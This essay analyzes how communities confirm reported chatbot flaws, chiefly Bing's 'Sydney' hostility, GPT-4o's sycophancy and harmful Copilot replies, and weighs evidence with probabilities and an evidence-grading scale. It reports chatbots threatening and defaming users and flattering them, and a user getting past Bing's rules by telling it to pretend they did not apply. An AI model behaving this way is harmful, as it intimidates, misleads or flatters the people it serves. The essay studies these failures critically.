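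Microsoft had the logs and may well have seen that most hostile sessions were long, but this could happen even if length did not cause hostility. Suppose every reply has a 1% chance of turning hostile, regardless of session length. A session of three questions then has about a 3% chance of containing a hostile reply, and a session of 30 has about a 26% chance. Long sessions could produce most of the complaints even though the thirtieth reply was no more likely to be hostile than the third. Hostility could also make sessions longer, since people tend to keep typing after an insulting reply. To test whether length matters, Microsoft would need to compare how often the third and thirtieth replies turn hostile in sessions that were civil until then, and its post does not give those figures.

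B&T's *Microsoft Hits The Brakes On Bing AI Chatbot* reports a cap on chat turns, and Microsoft soon allowed only five per session. But Roose noticed that Bing had also stopped discussing its feelings, its rules and its programming. Because both changes were in place, no one could tell from a fall in complaints which one had fixed the problem.

People also disagreed about how common the behavior was. In WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi called the cases "literally a handful" among about a million testers. The same story reports that many testers, including NPR's own, had strange experiences. Mehdi could count only the cases he knew of, so dividing them by a million would not give a reliable occurrence rate. Microsoft's blog post also reported that 71% of ratings on Bing's answers were thumbs-up,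 which is compatible with almost any rate of hostility below 29%.

### Screenshots that resemble one another

Most people who came to believe in Sydney never used Bing. They had seen screenshots, which are easy to fake. The LessWrong post *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* collected some of them and argued that they could be trusted because they shared failings and marks of machine writing, such as repetition, that a human would find hard to fake. Willison reasoned similarly about the *Avatar* screenshots. He thought they fitted the other examples too well to be fake, and that the poster's comment history looked like an ordinary Reddit user's.

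A quirk in a screenshot is strong evidence that the screenshot is genuine only if forgers are unlikely to reproduce it. Suppose that 80% of genuine hostile replies have some quirk, such as a run of short sentences that all begin the same way, but only 5% of forgeries would have it if the forger had never seen a genuine reply. The quirk is then 80/5 = 16 times as common in genuine replies as in forgeries, so someone who started with even odds should be about 94% confident that a screenshot with the quirk is genuine. If the quirk becomes famous and 70% of forgers copy it, the ratio drops to 80/70, or about 1.14, and the same person should be only about 53% confident.

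The best evidence comes from before the publicity, as with the Indian user's forum thread of November 2022. The next best is that Bing sometimes erased its own replies, a detail that anyone inventing a Sydney screenshot during the publicity would hardly have thought to include. They would have written something about being a good Bing. Ben Thompson lost several paragraphs about revenge before he could take a screenshot, and started recording his screen. The Associated Press reporter saw a toxic answer vanish within seconds and a fun fact about a cereal mascot appear in its place. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* reports that the philosopher Seth Lazar posted a screen recording of threats that disappeared in the same way.

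Marks of machine writing are less helpful than the LessWrong post suggests. They make it likely that a language model wrote the text, but not that Bing did. ChatGPT had been open to the public since November 2022, and a hoaxer could have asked it for a jealous search engine. (It would have needed some coaxing.)

Bing could search the web, so articles about its hostility became part of its input. Five days after von Hagen posted the rules, for example, Bing looked him up, found his tweet and called him a potential threat. Two honest strangers with separate accounts could now get similar hostile replies because Bing had retrieved the same article in both chats. These count as two independent reports for ruling out a forgery, but closer to one for judging whether Bing is hostile when nobody has brought up its reputation. The *Avatar* chat is better evidence on that point, since it began with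 a question about cinema times.

### What later models learned from the reports

Bing retrieved text about Sydney while it was answering, but later models could also learn about Sydney from their training data. On August 2, 2024, the Twitter user xlr8harder showed that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, could imitate Sydney in a rant about Kevin Roose. This was the base version, which is trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Its training text came largely from the web, where Sydney's transcripts and hundreds of articles about them had been available for well over a year. A commenter on the LessWrong post had predicted that the persona would end up in any future model trained on text from the internet.

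A Sydney-like reply from a newer model is poor evidence about what was wrong with Bing. The simplest explanation is that the newer model was trained on text about Sydney, which was widely publicized. Llama's rant about Roose strongly suggests this, because nothing else would explain why it singled him out. If Sydney had not been publicized, finding the same odd personality in models from two different companies would suggest a common cause, perhaps in the way large models develop.

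Testers can partly determine whether a model's hostility is an imitation of the reports about Bing's "Sydney" persona. They can run the same prompts on a model whose training text ends before those reports appeared in February 2023, such as GPT-J. They can also replace "Sydney" and "Bing" with invented names. If the hostility disappears with the names, the model was probably imitating the reports. If it remains, the published transcripts don't account for it, unless the model recognized the style of the story without the names.

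Any well-known anomaly can contaminate later tests. Once enough articles have been written about chatbots mentioning goblins, a model may mention goblins when a user asks about chatbots' habits, whether or not it has that habit itself.

### Who does the work

It takes a lot of people to make a flaw famous, and most of them do very little. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, analyzed 17,984 tweets from four cases in which users had accused an algorithm of bias:

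- Twitter's image cropping, which seemed to prefer white faces.
- ImageNet Roulette, an art project that labeled people's photographs, often offensively, in order to expose the data behind it.
- Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs as old paintings and made people of color look white.
- Apple Card, a credit card that seemed to give men higher limits than their wives.

The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by role by hand, then trained a program to sort the rest, which it did with 88% accuracy. They found five roles. Hypothesizing tweets proposed an explanation or a test. Data collection tweets, which the researchers also call evidence collection, supplied results. Amplification tweets passed on news and brought in other people, contextualization tweets connected the case to wider social or technical questions, and escalation tweets expressed anger or astonishment.

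| Role | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesizing | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Data collection | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Amplification | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Contextualization | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Escalation | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |
| Total tweets | 11,323 | 2,813 | 1,440 | 2,408 |

In each of the four cases Li and colleagues studied, between 86% and 94% of participants tweeted about the case only once. The accounts that tweeted most were seldom the ones that drew the most likes and retweets. In three of the cases, only one account was in the top ten for both. In the Apple Card case, the ten accounts with the most likes and retweets had a median of about 123,000 followers, compared with about 130 for participants outside the top lists.

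The cropping case and Portrait AI produced similar numbers of tweets with evidence, roughly 1,100 and 1,040, but the companies responded differently. Twitter apologized and eventually removed its algorithm. Portrait AI's developer added a note apologizing that the program had learned mostly from portraits of Europeans, but had not fixed it by the time of the study. Many people who posted their portraits weren't trying to test anything, so the amounts of real evidence may have differed more than these totals do. The Apple Card case had fewer than 90 tweets with evidence and about 2,050 that amplified it, and New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days. About a year and a half later, the regulator reported that it had found no illegal discrimination against women.

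Amplification determines whether anybody in authority looks, but it has little bearing on what they find. Li and colleagues argue that amplification and escalation deserve more credit because they get a response that careful testing alone often doesn't. That seems right, but a person who wants to know whether a flaw is real should count only the evidence from outside the last three roles. In the Sydney case, that leaves Liu, von Hagen, mirobin, Ars Technica and perhaps a few dozen people with their own transcripts. The rest of the attention came from people who had read their accounts, and from round-ups such as Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023).

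### Reproduction, cause and admission

People accept a flaw on three main grounds, and each can fail in its own way.

Independent reproduction shows that the behavior is not forged or peculiar to one account, but not why it occurs. If everyone copies the same prompt, it may show only that that prompt triggers the behavior.

Knowing a flaw's cause helps confirm it more when people can use the cause to predict other failures. With the explanation for glitch tokens, people could predict which other strings would fail and in which models. A cause that merely sounds plausible adds almost nothing, and people proposed many of these for Sydney's hostility. Willison suspected that Microsoft had relied on written instructions, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human preferences, and he pointed to the rule that replies should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". LessWrong commenters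 blamed old chat data, a larger model, the emoji and a hurried schedule. At the time they couldn't be sure which model it was. A Microsoft vice president had described the technology to the Associated Press as GPT-3.5, but it turned out to be an early GPT-4. The community was right to accept the flaw without agreeing on any of this, because the hostility was plain whatever its cause.

An admission by the developer persuades most people at once, because the company has the logs and little reason to confess to a fault that doesn't exist. A denial is much weaker evidence, because the company has an interest in it and its staff can rule out only the causes they know of, as the Claude Code complaints showed. An admission may also cover less than people assume. Microsoft admitted to the rules on February 14 and to a problem of tone in long sessions on February 15. It did not admit that short chats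 turned hostile, so its admission can't be cited as proof that they did. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told the Associated Press that it was "disingenuous" to treat the failures as a matter of tone, since Bing had defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

The Apple Card case suggests that a community can also rely on an outsider with the power to demand the data, though chatbot users seldom have one. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, had denied any bias, and few people believed it. The regulator's finding deserved more weight than the bank's word, though critics attacked the regulator's methods too.

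### When testers and measurements disagree

Evidence can also conflict inside a company. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes the company's account. OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good, and so had its A/B tests, which compare results between users given the new version and users given the old one. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. By late Sunday, two days after the release, it was changing the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

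The experts' sense that something was off was not enough reason by itself to stop the release. Experts who try out a new model often feel this way, and a company that stopped every time would rarely release anything. It is more useful to compare each kind of evidence with what the company would have seen if the update had been sound.

Suppose a tester complains about 10% of sound updates and 50% of sycophantic ones. A complaint then multiplies the odds of sycophancy by five. Suppose also that users in an A/B test prefer the new version in 60% of sound updates. They will probably prefer a version that flatters them more often, say 80% of the time. A good A/B result therefore doesn't offset the complaint, but multiplies the odds of sycophancy by another 80/60, or about 1.3. If 5% of updates are sycophantic, and the two kinds of evidence are otherwise unrelated, the probability of sycophancy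 after both results is about 26%. That is ample reason to spend a few days on a proper test, though it isn't proof.

Such a test wouldn't have been hard to design. The testers could have said what felt off, and somebody could have given both versions the same bad business plans and poor essays, hidden which version had answered, and counted the undeserved praise. A community should give an unease less weight the longer nobody can measure it, but people should try to measure it first.

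The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said each change "may have played a part" in the sycophancy, and thought that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding it in check. The company had not announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and later acknowledged that this was a failure of communication. However, people who noticed the change in the first days had seen no announcement that might have led them to expect a change, so their complaints were better evidence than complaints after an advertised release.

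OpenAI decided to let personality problems block future launches, as other safety problems do. Willison had called the company's first explanation relatively thin, but he was delighted with the second. Both explanations admitted the same flaw, but only the second gave outsiders enough detail to judge whether the proposed cause made sense.

### Provoked behavior

In February 2024, Davalos and Bass reported in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (2024) that Microsoft was investigating replies from Bing's chatbot, by then called Copilot, that users had called bizarre, disturbing and in some cases harmful. According to The Star's *Microsoft probes reports bot issued bizarre, harmful responses* (2024), Copilot told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't "care if you live or die". Microsoft answered that people had deliberately tried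 to bypass its safety filters, and that nobody using the service as intended would see such replies.

That answer combines a judgment with the factual claim that only deliberate provocation produced the replies. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024) contradicts this claim by listing harmful output in standard interactions too, but the entry is a machine-written summary without transcripts. A single complete transcript that began with an ordinary request would refute Microsoft's claim, but without one the matter stays open. Some people had certainly been sharing prompts for bringing Sydney back.

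Communities judge, with good reason, that provoked behavior doesn't count as a flaw. A language model continues whatever the user starts, so it is working properly when it continues a horror story with something horrible. An essay on the AI Incident Database's site compares Roose's conversation to improvised theater, where the first rule is to accept a partner's premise and build on it. One LessWrong commenter complained that people who coax a chatbot into misbehaving demand a resistance to misuse that nobody expects of any other tool. A determined user can also get almost any sentence out of almost any model with enough attempts, so counting such sentences would make every chatbot equally faulty.

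The opposing argument is that provocation can't fully explain Bing's behavior if the same provocation gets a polite refusal from one chatbot and a threat from another. Telling a search engine that it has the year wrong counts as provocation only because the search engine reacted badly. Customers get annoyed, argue, and ask impertinent questions, and a product for the public has to cope with that. Other chatbots did cope. The Associated Press noted that ChatGPT was far less likely to produce insults, usually because it declined to engage. Another LessWrong commenter argued that users were poking Bing rather than programming it, and that the particular flavor of its reactions came from the model.

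Both sides are right about some of the transcripts:

| What the user did | Case | What a hostile reply reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Asked an ordinary question and corrected the answer | *Avatar* showtimes | A great deal about the chatbot |
| Had it read about its own bad press | mirobin, Tom's Hardware | A good deal, though the articles supplied the quarrel |
| Asked a leading question | Von Hagen, Roose | Something, if the reply goes well beyond the question |
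| Asked it to invent a villain | Ben Thompson | Very little |
| Wrote text meant to defeat the filters | Copilot in 2024, by Microsoft's account | That the filters can fail |

Most of Ben Thompson's chat with Bing belongs low in the table. Bing at first politely declined to discuss revenge. It described ways of taking revenge on von Hagen only when Thompson told it to pretend that its rules did not apply, and then it erased the answer. In a new session, he asked it to imagine an AI that was its opposite. Bing named this AI Venom and suggested how it might punish Kevin Liu. Later, though, after Thompson called it a girl and refused to apologize, Bing told him, without being asked to, that he was not a good person and that it would report him.

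Something similar happened in Roose's transcript when he tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him sensible advice about rakes, then went back to declaring its love. A model that only follows the user's lead should have stayed with gardening, although the earlier romantic exchanges were still part of its input and made more romance likely. For a clean test, a researcher could start from the same long conversation many times, ask about rakes each time, and count how often the chatbot went back to declaring its love.

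For a community to accept a flaw as real, it has to recur under stated conditions, which can include provoking the model. The claim that "Bing threatens people" was too broad to test, but other people could and did test the claim that Bing often becomes hostile when a user has it read about the leak of its rules. How much a company should care about a flaw is a separate question that depends on how many people will meet those conditions without trying to.

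### From a single sighting to an explained flaw

Arguments about whether a flaw is "confirmed" often go nowhere because people mean different amounts of evidence by the word. A scale with six grades allows a more exact answer:

| Grade | What the evidence consists of | Cases | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single sighting | One record or account | A short story that Bing erased halfway through, which the user could not recreate; Llama's imitation of Sydney | None known |
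| 2. Several reports | Many records, perhaps from people who had read one another's | Hostile Copilot replies of 2024; Apple Card | Microsoft blamed provocation; Goldman Sachs denied bias, and the regulator found no illegal discrimination |
| 3. Independent reports | Records from people with separate access, some from before the publicity | Bing's hostility up to February 13, 2023 | None yet |
| 4. Reproduced | Someone else obtained the behavior under stated conditions | Bing's hostility from February 14, 2023 | Microsoft admitted it for long sessions |
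| 5. Located | Changing one part of the system removes the behavior | GPT-4o's sycophancy; Twitter's cropping | Admitted, and withdrawn |
| 6. Explained | The cause predicts where the behavior will and won't appear | Glitch tokens; the Claude faults of August 2025 | Patched in ChatGPT; admitted by Anthropic |

The developer's position has its own column because it can change even when the public evidence doesn't. If the developer admits to a flaw at grade 2, that is a good reason to believe in it, but a denial is a poor reason to stop believing in a flaw at grade 4.

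Some of these grades are debatable. GPT-4o's sycophancy gets no higher than grade 5 because OpenAI withdrew the whole update at once, which showed that the fault was in the update but not which of its several changes mattered. Llama's imitation is at grade 1 only because the evidence is one user's demonstration. The model's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power could raise it to grade 4 by repeating the prompt and counting the results. Apple Card could fairly be graded lower, despite its many testimonies, because the only body that examined the bank's records did not support the charge.

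Bing's hostility will probably stay at grade 4. To raise the grade, somebody would have to run the 2023 model with and without the hidden rules, in short and long sessions, and with web search on and off. Outsiders could have tried some of this until August 6, 2024, when Microsoft removed Creative Mode, a setting that let users reach the old model.
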